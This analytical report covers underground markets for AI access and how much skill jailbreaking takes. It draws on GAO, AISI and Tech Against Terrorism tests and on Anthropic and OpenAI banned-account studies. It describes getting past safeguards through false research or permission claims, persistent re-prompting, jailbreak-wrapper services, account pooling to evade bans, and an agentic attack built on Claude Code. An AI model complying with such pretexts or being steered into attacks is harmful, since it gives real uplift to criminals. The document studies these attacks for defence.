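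Okta, which sells software for checking users' identities, based its view of the customers partly on fraudulent sign-ups to AI services. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that the most common email domain belonged to a Chinese provider, and that many connections came through privacy services popular in China. This is good evidence of where the customers live, but weaker evidence of what they want. Getting around a regional block is reason enough to use a relay, and ITPro notes that other buyers just want a lower price.

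A reseller in Pogorelec's article charged $0.053 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to a GLM model, about 95% below the official price of $1.12. This discount does not prove theft, because anyone can run an open-weight GLM model and the reseller may have found cheap computers.

Some customers intend harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a China-linked hacking group, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another China-linked group tried to use software that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google describes these methods as ways around billing and safety guardrails. They help users avoid bans, but pooling accounts does not change how a model responds, so users still need a jailbreak for harmful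 requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Ordinary customers therefore help hide the criminals who use a relay, because a few harmful requests are harder to find among thousands of coding questions. A relay that served only hackers would stand out. Okta adds that when someone commits a crime through stolen access, investigators struggle to trace it to its source.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. These checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk, which may make stolen accounts more attractive.

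### Accounts meant for vetted users

Someone who stole an account for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, could sell something close to a permanent jailbreak, one that the buyer would not need to repair after each patch.

A trade in such accounts is a plausible danger, but so far it is undocumented, and it might stay small. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a small number of trusted organisations, so it would know whose account was being used oddly. A seller who lost an account could not easily replace it, and could hardly offer buyers a guarantee. Anyone able to steal an account might also prefer to use it quietly, since each customer would make discovery more likely.

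Criminals are most likely to get access by stealing it from inside an organisation. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud systems, switched on AI services and then asked for higher limits on computing power. Someone who did the same inside a vetted organisation might gain its permissions and use the models at its expense. Criminals could get this kind of access even if nobody sold it.

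### How a service replaces skill

When a customer of a wrapper service types a plain request, the service adds a jailbreak, chooses a model, sends the request from an account the operator controls and returns the answer. If the model refuses, the operator can change the prompt or switch to another model. The customer doesn't need to know about any of these steps.

One repair serves every customer, which keeps the price down. Suppose a jailbreak fails once a month, a replacement costs C dollars, and each customer pays P dollars a month. To cover the cost of repairs, the operator needs at least this many customers:

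N = C / P

At Kriminal's lowest price of $12.99, 24 subscribers would cover a $300 jailbreak, FAR.AI's upper figure for the weaker models it tested. FAR.AI's figure for the stronger models is $14,000, which would take at least 1,078 subscribers at $12.99, or 142 at $99. The operator would need more subscribers than this because it must also pay for accounts and for the model's answers.

Few services are likely to have that many paying customers. The service whose leaked code Kommersant described had about 200. A cheap service therefore has good reason to choose a model that is easy to jailbreak, or an open-weight model that needs no jailbreak, whatever it advertises. Strong safeguards may not stop people from selling access to the best models, but they should raise the price a seller has to charge or the number of customers it needs.

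Customers depend on the operator to fix the service whenever it stops working. Customers who cannot judge the answers cannot tell a good service from a bad one, and may keep paying for advice that does not work.

Customers must also trust a criminal with their requests and payment details. Pogorelec reports that in 2026 a breach of WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. A wrapper's operator, and anyone who hacks the operator, may therefore hold records of the wrapper's customers.

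Buyers can depend on sellers without depending on any one of them. A person who loses a $13 subscription can look for another the same day, as long as rival services exist. But those services may all rely on a few working jailbreaks or a few suppliers of stolen accounts, which would make misuse more concentrated than one would guess from the number of sellers. Nobody has traced enough services back to their suppliers to know.

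### Advertisements and working goods

An advertisement for a criminal AI service doesn't prove that the service works or even exists, because criminals cheat one another. Rapid7, another security company, found that many of these services were short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. WormGPT's creator closed the original in August 2023, but other sellers have kept using the name because buyers recognise it. A 2026 headline about "WormGPT" may therefore refer to an unrelated product.

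Researchers often cannot verify sellers' claims. *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a service that had its own website and that its operators advertised openly. The security company Trellix could not independently verify the claims made for it. The seller of the hacking tool that runs on stolen keys claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the only evidence was a display in the tool itself.

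Praise from other forum members is also weak evidence that a product is genuine. Sophos saw two newcomers offer cheap access to several models, and other members soon endorsed them. The endorsements may have been honest, but sellers can also write their own or ask friends for them, and unknown sellers have a strong incentive to do so because many forum members suspect that these products are scams.

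Most of what the public knows about this market comes from companies that sell protection against it. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal, for example, carries an advertisement for a longer report that tells readers they have "six months to prepare". Such companies gain when a threat looks new and urgent, and they have little reason to publish articles about services that nobody used. But ThreatDown also showed that Kriminal's claims were false, and Sophos stated what it had not tested, so their technical findings deserve more trust than their predictions.

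Some evidence does not depend on the seller's word. Kriminal's code showed which models it used, and a breach can show how many people signed up, though that number can mislead because people who register often never pay. Pogorelec also gives figures from the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, while talk of jailbreaking rose by about three quarters. The best-known brands apparently contributed little to the growing interest in jailbreaks.

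A working product may also add little to what the buyer could have done alone. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-research arm, studied how attackers used AI and found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Most of the time an attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker who was refused switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. These attackers had no obvious need for a $99 subscription, though they already knew enough to run attacks, and a complete beginner might have struggled more.

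Monthly subscriptions and replacement guarantees are weak evidence that customers depend on sellers to keep jailbreaks working. The guarantees that Google found cover accounts, not prompts, and a monthly price shows only how the seller wants to be paid. Sales records would be much better evidence. If customers of a wrapper service kept renewing after developers patched free jailbreaks, while users of free prompts gave up, they would be paying for the sellers' skill. If customers left as soon as they could get a cheap account elsewhere, they had probably been paying for access.

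## Tests of how much skill it takes to get past safeguards

A beginner who can get past a model's safeguards in an evening has little reason to look for a teacher or pay a seller. Campaign groups, auditors and government researchers have all tested how hard this is, and their results seem to conflict. Plain questions or persistence were enough in some tests, while professionals needed most of a working day in others.

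### One question, one answer

For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, measured how often models help someone who makes almost no effort. Its testers put almost 2,500 questions, all in English, to 27 models and never followed up after a refusal.

The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all answers gave "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search would easily find. Hadley (2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the testers judged this by running automated web searches on the same question and comparing the results with the model's answer.

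The testers worded each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no reason, and with a claim to be a researcher. Models complied with 17% of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that mentioned research, although the technical content was identical. A false excuse that gets a model to give forbidden help is a very simple jailbreak that nobody needs to be taught, although Hadley says the test involved no jailbreaks. The attackers whom Cisco Talos studied mostly got help in a similar way, by claiming to have permission.

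Part of the rise from 17% to 42% comes from developers having to choose how much weight models give to users' stated reasons. Some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and a model that ignored every stated reason would be much less useful to them. Even when users claimed to be researchers, the models complied less than half the time.

The averages are also weak evidence about the best-known chatbots, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Anyone could download two models whose safety training other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

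The ranking warrants some caution because it rests on few answers per model. The 27 models gave almost 2,500 answers, or about 92 each. The questions covered 26 kinds of misuse, each worded in three ways, so each model gave little more than one answer per combination. This is enough to show that models differ widely, but not to separate two models with similar scores.

Refusal rates also varied widely by topic. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, which includes hiding one's activities from the police. Hadley thinks developers prepared for the questions they expected. That is plausible, but developers also have a reason to be more lenient with questions about knives or privacy, which have many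 more innocent uses than questions about bombs.

Another test supports the same conclusion. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the campaign group CCDH had testers pose as teenagers who wanted to plan violence, and eight of ten chatbots helped them.

### Up to twelve hours of persistence

Hadley calls the benchmark's figures a lower bound because real users try again after a refusal. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried again after being refused.

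GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests from spring 2026 on the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Two platforms produced plans for a vehicle bomb in a major US city. The third produced a plan for a drone attack on electrical substations, and the fourth produced a plan for an attack on substations with firearms. GAO has not disclosed which platform produced which plan.

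Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these measures with what GAO calls common techniques.

GAO then checked whether the plans would work, partly by consulting the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, notes that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken.

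The investigators' success seems to have come from persistence. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO recalls going through more than 300 of the agency's prompts with one of the companies. The company said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Those thirds account for all the prompts, yet GAO says it also obtained harmful answers. Either the thirds are very rough, or some answers that looked benign individually became useful to an attacker when combined.

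It is less certain how well a beginner would have done. GAO cautions that the time needed can vary with the topic and the user's experience. Walsh directs its audits of IT and cybersecurity, so his investigators may have been more comfortable with software than most people. But they used common techniques, which suggests that a patient ordinary user could have learned them. GAO also tested each platform only once, so a success shows that a plan could be obtained, but not how often other people would succeed.

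Anthropic told GAO it did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it could not verify the findings, and it objected to the comparison between models. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four said their products had improved since the tests. That may well be true, but only repeating the tests could show whether the same techniques now fail.

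Researchers writing for GNET also obtained dangerous answers through long conversations, without technical skill. They noticed that some developers, including Anthropic, can end a chat that reaches a dangerous topic, while other developers' models let the user continue after a safety filter has triggered. Ending the chat makes patience less useful because the user has to start again after each failure.

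### Hours of expert work

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had the harder task of finding a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested. The time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours, but the institute says that it is rising only for certain models and certain kinds of harm. Davies said in December 2025 that getting help with biological misuse took five hours of work, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. He also found that differences in general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models withstood jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards. A developer that neglects this work can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

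Criminals might need longer than the institute's experts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic let British and American government researchers examine its classifiers. If the timed tests included this kind of help, seven hours underestimates how long an outsider would need. But criminals can copy techniques that researchers have published, and they can stop as soon as they get the one answer they want.

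Dollar estimates show a similar spread. FAR.AI's range from under $300 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. A bounty, such as the one a forum member recalled for Claude, is a weaker guide because it reflects what a developer will pay to learn of a weakness, not what an attacker would spend. Its size also doesn't show how many people can claim it.

Press reports about biological weapons seem at first to contradict the institute's figures. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes transcripts in which public models gave scientists instructions for obtaining genetic material and assembling dangerous pathogens. The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade, and that experts judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts.

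Some people probably got answers that the safeguards should have stopped, even though they had no method that would work every time. It is unlikely that hundreds of people each spent hours finding a universal jailbreak. The scientists also had the advantage of knowing what to ask and how to recognise a good answer. The companies maintain that their tools do not give enough information to cause real-world harm.

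### One answer or steady access

The testers were trying to do different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Test | What counted as success | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | One useful answer to one question | A single attempt |
| GAO | One workable attack plan | Less than 12 hours of repeated attempts |
| AI Security Institute | A method that works across a class of requests | Ten minutes to seven hours of expert time, depending on the model |

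A safeguard can block nearly every attempt and still give a persistent user one answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. But someone who needs 20 separate answers would need about 400 attempts, and the roughly 380 failures give the developer many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak that works three times out of four cuts that to about 27 attempts.

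Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from refusals, which raises their chances, and a model may refuse the same request for the same reason every time. The arithmetic still explains why GAO could succeed against models that often refused, and why someone who wants help every week would value a jailbreak that took an expert all day to find.

The choice of model also affects how much skill is needed. Users can often switch to a model with weaker safeguards, as Boko Haram's members did, but they can seldom switch to a less protected subject, because the subject depends on what they want to do. A user may get advice on covering their tracks from most models just by asking, but the same models have much stronger safeguards against helping with a biological weapon.

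A beginner is therefore most likely to need a specialist when seeking repeated help from a well-defended model on a well-guarded subject. Such cases are a small part of all misuse, but they may include some of the most dangerous.

### When a specialist is worth the trouble

Suppose a specialist needs s hours to find a working jailbreak and a beginner needs m times as long. Going through a specialist costs the user another t hours, spent finding one and making sure that he is neither a fraud nor a police officer. If k users share the cost of each jailbreak, the specialist is the cheaper choice when:

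m × s > s / k + t

Suppose a beginner takes three times as long as a specialist to jailbreak a model, finding a specialist takes five hours, and 100 users share each jailbreak. If a model takes the specialist ten minutes, the beginner needs half an hour alone, far less than the five hours needed to find help. If it takes the specialist seven hours, the beginner needs 21 hours alone but only about five through the specialist, whose work comes to about four minutes per user. Going through the specialist becomes faster once a model takes the specialist more than about an hour and 40 minutes.

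The ten-minute and seven-hour figures come from the AI Security Institute. The other numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values. Stronger safeguards make specialists more valuable even if beginners still take only three times as long, because a beginner would then need 21 hours instead of 30 minutes. In practice the gap in skill probably widens too, since many beginners would never get past the best-defended models.

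In the example, stronger safeguards still deter some people, because they raise the minimum time needed to misuse the model from half an hour to five hours. Those who continue are more likely to go through a specialist, so the remaining misuse depends on fewer people.

Sharing a jailbreak reduces the specialist time needed per user. If the developer detects and patches the jailbreak after two people have used it, each user's share of the specialist's work is three and a half hours, and the total per user rises to eight and a half. If every user needs a fresh jailbreak, the total rises to 12 hours. A user who considers the help worth ten hours of effort would go ahead in the first case but not the second.

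Evidence from forums counts against the argument that stronger safeguards favour specialists. Few of the cybercriminals whom Hughes and colleagues studied seem to have hired anyone when free jailbreaks became unreliable. Perhaps they did not want the help badly enough, or perhaps they expected sellers to cheat them, which would make t very high.

The Boko Haram commanders whom foreign trainers visited in their camps did not have to search for a specialist or wonder whether to trust him. Stronger safeguards should therefore increase dependence on specialists most in groups that already have one, and push isolated users towards weaker models or lead them to give up misuse altogether.

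### Lone testers and coached groups

Most of these tests imitate one person working alone. Tech Against Terrorism's testers gave up after a single refusal, and CCDH's posed as individual teenagers. GAO's investigators persisted, but they set out to learn what a malicious user could get from each platform by itself.

Tests with a single account make safeguards look stronger than they would be against a coached group like Boko Haram's AI units. They leave out the group's other options, which include a trainer's help, other models and spare accounts. The group can also divide a suspicious project among accounts so that no single account shows the whole of it. A suspension that might stop a lone user for good would delay a group with spare accounts by only a few minutes.

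Tests by professionals understate how hard it is for beginners to get past safeguards. What takes an expert seven hours might take a novice weeks, or the novice might never manage it. These tests are a better guide to what a group with an expert on call could do, since the group needs only one person with that skill.

None of these tests compared beginners who had a coach with beginners who did not. An experiment could do so safely with harmless requests that a developer has set a model to refuse. The researchers would randomly assign beginners to three groups and give one nothing, another a working recipe, and the last a recipe and an experienced coach. Everyone would have the same number of accounts, so that extra access could not be mistaken for skill. After a few days, the developer would patch the recipe.

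If only the coached beginners got past the safeguards again after the patch, brokers would matter for more than handing out prompts. If the beginners given no help had found their own way in before the patch, and found another after it, coaching would be convenient but unnecessary. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a weakly defended model and a strongly defended one, because the answer may well differ between them.

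## Records of banned accounts, and whether misuse concentrates in a few people

Testers have to imitate malicious users, but AI companies can observe real ones. When a company bans an account, it can go back over what the user asked for, and some companies publish what they find. These records are the most direct evidence on whether a few people are behind most misuse. That claim can mean three different things:

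- A few people find most of the jailbreaks that others use.
- A few people send most of the harmful requests.
- A few people cause most of the harm.

A few people may find most of the jailbreaks, send most of the requests that use them, or do most of the harm, and any one of these can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a jailbreak, a thousand people each try it once, and one of them uses the answer to shut down a hospital's computers. One person found the jailbreak and another did all the harm, but each user sent only one request. A developer that looked only for its busiest accounts would have missed the attacker.

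To measure concentration, researchers rank people from the most active to the least active and add up what the most active ones did:

C(p) = misuse by the most active fraction p of people / all misuse

C(0.1) is the share of misuse that the most active tenth of people are responsible for. It would be 10% if everyone did the same amount. "Misuse" can mean jailbreaks found, requests sent or damage done, and C(0.1) may be different for each.

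### How few offenders commit most crime

Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues examined police records for boys born in Philadelphia in 1945 and found that 6% of the boys accounted for about 52% of the group's contacts with the police. The same boys made up 18% of those who had any police contact. Crime therefore looks more concentrated when the comparison includes people who never offend.

Later studies show the same gap. On average, the most active 10% of a whole population commit about 66% of its crime, while the most active 10% of offenders commit about 41% of the crime committed by offenders. These shares vary little between youths and adults, or between the United States and other countries. Banned accounts belong to people who have already broken a rule, so the 41% figure is the fairer comparison.

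Misuse of AI could be much more concentrated in a few people than burglary or assault is, because one person with a simple program can send a model thousands of requests in a night, while a burglar can break into only a few houses. Police records also measure how often people were caught, so they may exaggerate the share of crime committed by offenders whom officers already know and watch.

Chance also produces some concentration. Suppose everyone in a group is equally inclined to misuse a model and sends one harmful request a month on average, at random times. In any one month, about 37% of them would send nothing and 8% would send three or more requests. The busiest tenth would send about 30% of the total. A company that examined only one month of records could easily mistake them for a small core of dedicated abusers.

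### Busy members of cybercrime forums

Research on cybercrime forums is closer to the subject, although most of it predates chatbots. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) analysed a leaked database from the forum Nulled.io, covering January 2015 to May 2016. The study used a language model to label about 121,000 opening posts as harmless, ambiguous or openly about crime. The model agreed with human judges 83% of the time on a test set of 100 posts.

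A clustering algorithm then separated the most active users from the rest. Of the 33,127 people who had started a thread, 2,885 (about 9%) were in the active group. They wrote an average of 4.53 crime-related opening posts, compared with 0.59 for everyone else. Multiplying these averages by the size of each group gives about 13,100 posts from the active users and 17,800 from the others, so the active 9% wrote about 42% of these posts.

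The algorithm also considered other kinds of posts and how many weeks each person was active. If it had picked the 2,885 people with the most crime-related posts, their share would have been at least as high and probably higher. The choice of comparison group also makes a large difference here. Nearly 300,000 people posted on the forum, and most only replied to others. The active group was about 1% of everyone who posted, but nobody classified the replies, so the group's share of all crime-related posts is unknown.

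Records of actual attacks show a similar pattern. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) examines website defacement, in which a hacker replaces a site's pages with their own message. Ten defacers carried out about 30% of the attacks over six months, and the most active made about 22,700, or 8%. But the three most active defacers worldwide made fewer than ten attacks on Russia or Ukraine. Some minor defacers made many more there, and the ten most active against Ukraine carried out about 40% of the attacks on it. A list of the world's most active defacers would therefore have been little help in protecting Ukrainian websites.

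Being busy or well known is also a poor guide to how much harm a criminal does. People the researchers interviewed said that gangs publicise defacements as advertising, while established leaders prefer to stay anonymous and make money. *Under the Underground* (2018) cites Dupont's study of ten cybercriminals who worked together, in which the most popular member did not control the most botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Ten people are too few to support a general rule, but the result fits what the interviewees said.

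*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes a search of underground forums for convicted cybercriminals. Of 836 aliases linked to them, 380 matched the name of at least one forum account, but only 25 clearly belonged to the same person as the account. Some of the other criminals may have used different names or forums. Even so, a researcher who studied only the forum accounts would have had little chance of recognising most of these criminals.

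### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest published analysis of AI account records concerns hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They excluded banned accounts that lacked enough detail to analyse.

They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking methods. ATT&CK groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining access to a system. The accounts had used Claude for all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

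Most people wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 accounts had the highest average risk score of any group the researchers identified by technique.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors:

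risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

When factors are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole score zero. That makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to identify which accounts deserved attention, so they added their three components instead. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, as does a beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident.

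The score therefore measures how worrying an account is, not how much damage it did. It also cannot reveal extreme concentration of misuse. The average account scored 46.8 and the maximum is 100, so a hacker who caused a thousand times as much damage as a typical account holder could score only about twice the average.

The study also doesn't show who sent the most requests. Its 13,873 observations record which techniques an account used, and the researchers drew them from summaries of its activity. Someone who asked for help with one piece of malware 500 times might look much the same as someone who asked five times. The observations average about 17 per account, close to the median of 16, so a few accounts did not supply most of them. But this only means that most accounts used a similar range of techniques.

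### The rise in risk scores

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic attributes this partly to less skilled users doing work inside victims' networks that once required an expert. For example, use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better models could also have contributed, because the score includes what the model adds. A person with the same skill and plan might score higher with a more capable Claude. The researchers report the share of accounts above a cut-off, so a modest increase in many scores just below it could produce a large jump in that share.

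Anthropic also writes that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing. That may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected sample does not show it. To show growth, Anthropic would need to count all the accounts it found in each period and adjust for changes in its number of users and in how hard it looked.

If the rise is real, it suggests that risk is spreading to more users. By the second half of the year, more than half of the accounts in the sample were at medium risk or above, which makes it unlikely that only a tiny group matters. A tiny group could still cause most of the actual damage, because someone with a medium score may never have attacked anybody.

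### Technical skill and risk

The researchers tested whether the most technically skilled users were also the most dangerous. Skill is part of the risk score, so they removed it from the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

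The number of techniques an account used correlated about as weakly with its risk score (0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The range of techniques a hacker could use was once a rough sign of experience, but a model can now supply many of them.

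Guru and colleagues also found that removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.28, because the two rankings share every other component and were bound to be similar.

Anthropic's sampling method may have made even that correlation too low. A beginner probably had to do something alarming before Anthropic noticed, while an expert could attract attention just by writing good malware. If so, the beginners in the sample would be unusually dangerous for their level of skill. The most careful experts may be missing, since they know how to make a harmful project look like ordinary security work. People banned after one or two crude requests are probably also missing, because they left too little detail to analyse.

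Anthropic measured these users' skill at hacking, not their skill at jailbreaking. Many of them may not have needed much of a jailbreak, since claiming to have permission often works.

To measure jailbreak skill, Anthropic would have to check whether users fixed failed jailbreaks themselves or returned with new ones that also appeared in other people's accounts. Its study did not include this analysis, so it cannot show whether a few skilled jailbreakers were supplying the other account holders.

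### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

The highest-risk user in the study, with the maximum score of 100, was a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic made the group's campaign public in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

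GTG-1002 stood out for how it combined its tools. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming tasks, to existing security-testing software. Claude could then run the software, read the results and decide what to do next. It worked through the stages of an attack, from studying a target to taking its data, and needed human input at only a few important moments.

ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation. An ATT&CK listing would show that an attacker stole passwords and copied files, but not whether a person spent a week doing it or an AI agent did it alone in an afternoon. The additive score does count automation, as part of the model's contribution to the harm. A score of 100 also requires the maximum for threat and impact, and GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group with important victims.

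Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users will increasingly stand out by their scaffolding, the software they build around a model so that it can carry out a long task by itself. One case cannot establish that, however serious it is. But if they are right, scaffolding could spread as jailbreaks do. One skilled person could build it and give or sell it to people who could not build it themselves. Guru and colleagues warn that people with little skill may come to run expert-level systems.

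GTG-1002 is good evidence that one organised group can do a great deal of harm with a model, but weak evidence that such groups depend on exceptional jailbreakers. Anthropic says the operators manipulated Claude Code into taking part, but we cannot tell from a score of 100 how difficult that was or whether they learned the method from someone else.

### Clusters of accounts

OpenAI's published cases usually concern groups of linked accounts. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network is often a better unit to count than an account, because the people in it share an employer or a purpose. But a network can be a whole office or one person with several accounts, so the number of networks is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

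Investigators often need information from outside the AI company to connect accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. Someone had registered at least one of the ChatGPT accounts with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered an operation in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police officers. These activities might have looked like the work of several unrelated groups if investigators had seen only the requests.

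The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. People using the first cluster wrote social media posts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and tried to harass Chinese dissidents. They were probably a social media team at a private company that worked for provincial governments.

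This team uploaded reports to ChatGPT that discussed keeping backup Facebook accounts and separating their activities so that Facebook would not notice any coordination. The team might well have treated its ChatGPT accounts similarly, which would make it hard for OpenAI to find them all. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were in either cluster.

Neither operation seems to have had much effect, since most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. Many of the requests were ones anyone might make, such as for a short comment about electricity bills. The model refused to write personal attacks on one of the dissidents. A well-organised team can therefore send many requests without jailbreaking the model or doing much harm.

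More recent cases also show that only a small part of an operation may pass through the AI accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated posts led to a much larger operation, which included a website full of copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the material the centre published was these workers' own research, not AI output.

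Automation makes the number of requests an even weaker guide to the number of people behind them. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scam in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts themselves and used an automated chatbot for other messages, so the number of requests would depend on how busy the chatbot was and wouldn't show how many criminals were involved.

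Google's findings show an even sharper contrast between volume and harm. Mitchell reports that Google regularly sees coordinated attempts to copy its models by collecting their answers, and that some of these attempts involve more than 100 million prompts. The people behind them used stolen logins, fraudulent accounts and relays to hide where the prompts came from. In another case, attackers who had broken into a cloud system took less than six hours to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for an AI agent.

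If Google ranked misuse by number of prompts, attempts to copy its models would probably far outnumber everything else. Theft of login details might make up a tiny share, although it could directly harm many more people. Rankings by volume will also probably become less meaningful over time. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several AI agents working together. One person with such a system can generate as many requests as a large team, so requests could become more concentrated without any change in who is misusing the models.

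### Why accounts mislead

Account records can differ greatly from the behaviour of the people behind them. Suppose 100 people misuse a model. Ninety send one harmful request each, and the other ten send 91 each. The busiest tenth of people then send 910 of the 1,000 requests, or 91%.

If everyone has one account, the records show this correctly. Now suppose that each heavy user spreads their requests evenly over ten accounts. There are 190 accounts in total, and each of the heavy users' 100 accounts sends 9.1 requests on average. The busiest tenth consists of 19 accounts, which send:

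19 × 9.1 ≈ 173 requests, or about 17% of the total

Misuse now looks fairly evenly spread, although the same ten people are still sending 91% of the requests.

A reseller can create the opposite illusion. Suppose that all 100 people send ten requests each, so that the busiest tenth send only 10%. Fifty of them have their own accounts, while the other fifty buy access from a reseller who puts them all through one account. The reseller's account sends 500 requests and each of the others sends ten. There are 51 accounts, so the busiest tenth is about five accounts, which send:

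500 + (4 × 10) = 540 requests, or 54% of the total

| Situation | Sent by the busiest tenth of people | Sent by the busiest tenth of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heavy users with one account each | 91% | 91% |
| Ten heavy users with ten accounts each | 91% | About 17% |
| 100 equal users, half of them sharing a reseller's account | 10% | About 54% |

A real company has both kinds of user, so it cannot tell from the accounts alone whether it is overestimating or underestimating concentration. It can link accounts that belong to the same person to correct for people who split their activity. If it linked each heavy user's ten accounts in the example, it would again find that ten people sent 91% of the requests.

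But linking accounts makes pooled ones more misleading. A reseller who moves customers among twenty accounts leaves signs that the accounts are connected, such as a shared payment method. An investigator who links them will see what looks like one very heavy user, when there may be hundreds of unrelated customers. This also matters for Anthropic's 832 accounts, because the study treats each account as one "actor".

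It is sometimes unclear who should count as the user. In Boko Haram's AI units, a few operators put questions to a model on behalf of many fighters. Misuse would look much more concentrated in a count of these operators than in a count of everyone who wanted the answers. The number of operators is more useful for predicting what happens if a company cuts off access, but demand is better estimated from the number of people asking.

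### Discovery, harm and requests compared

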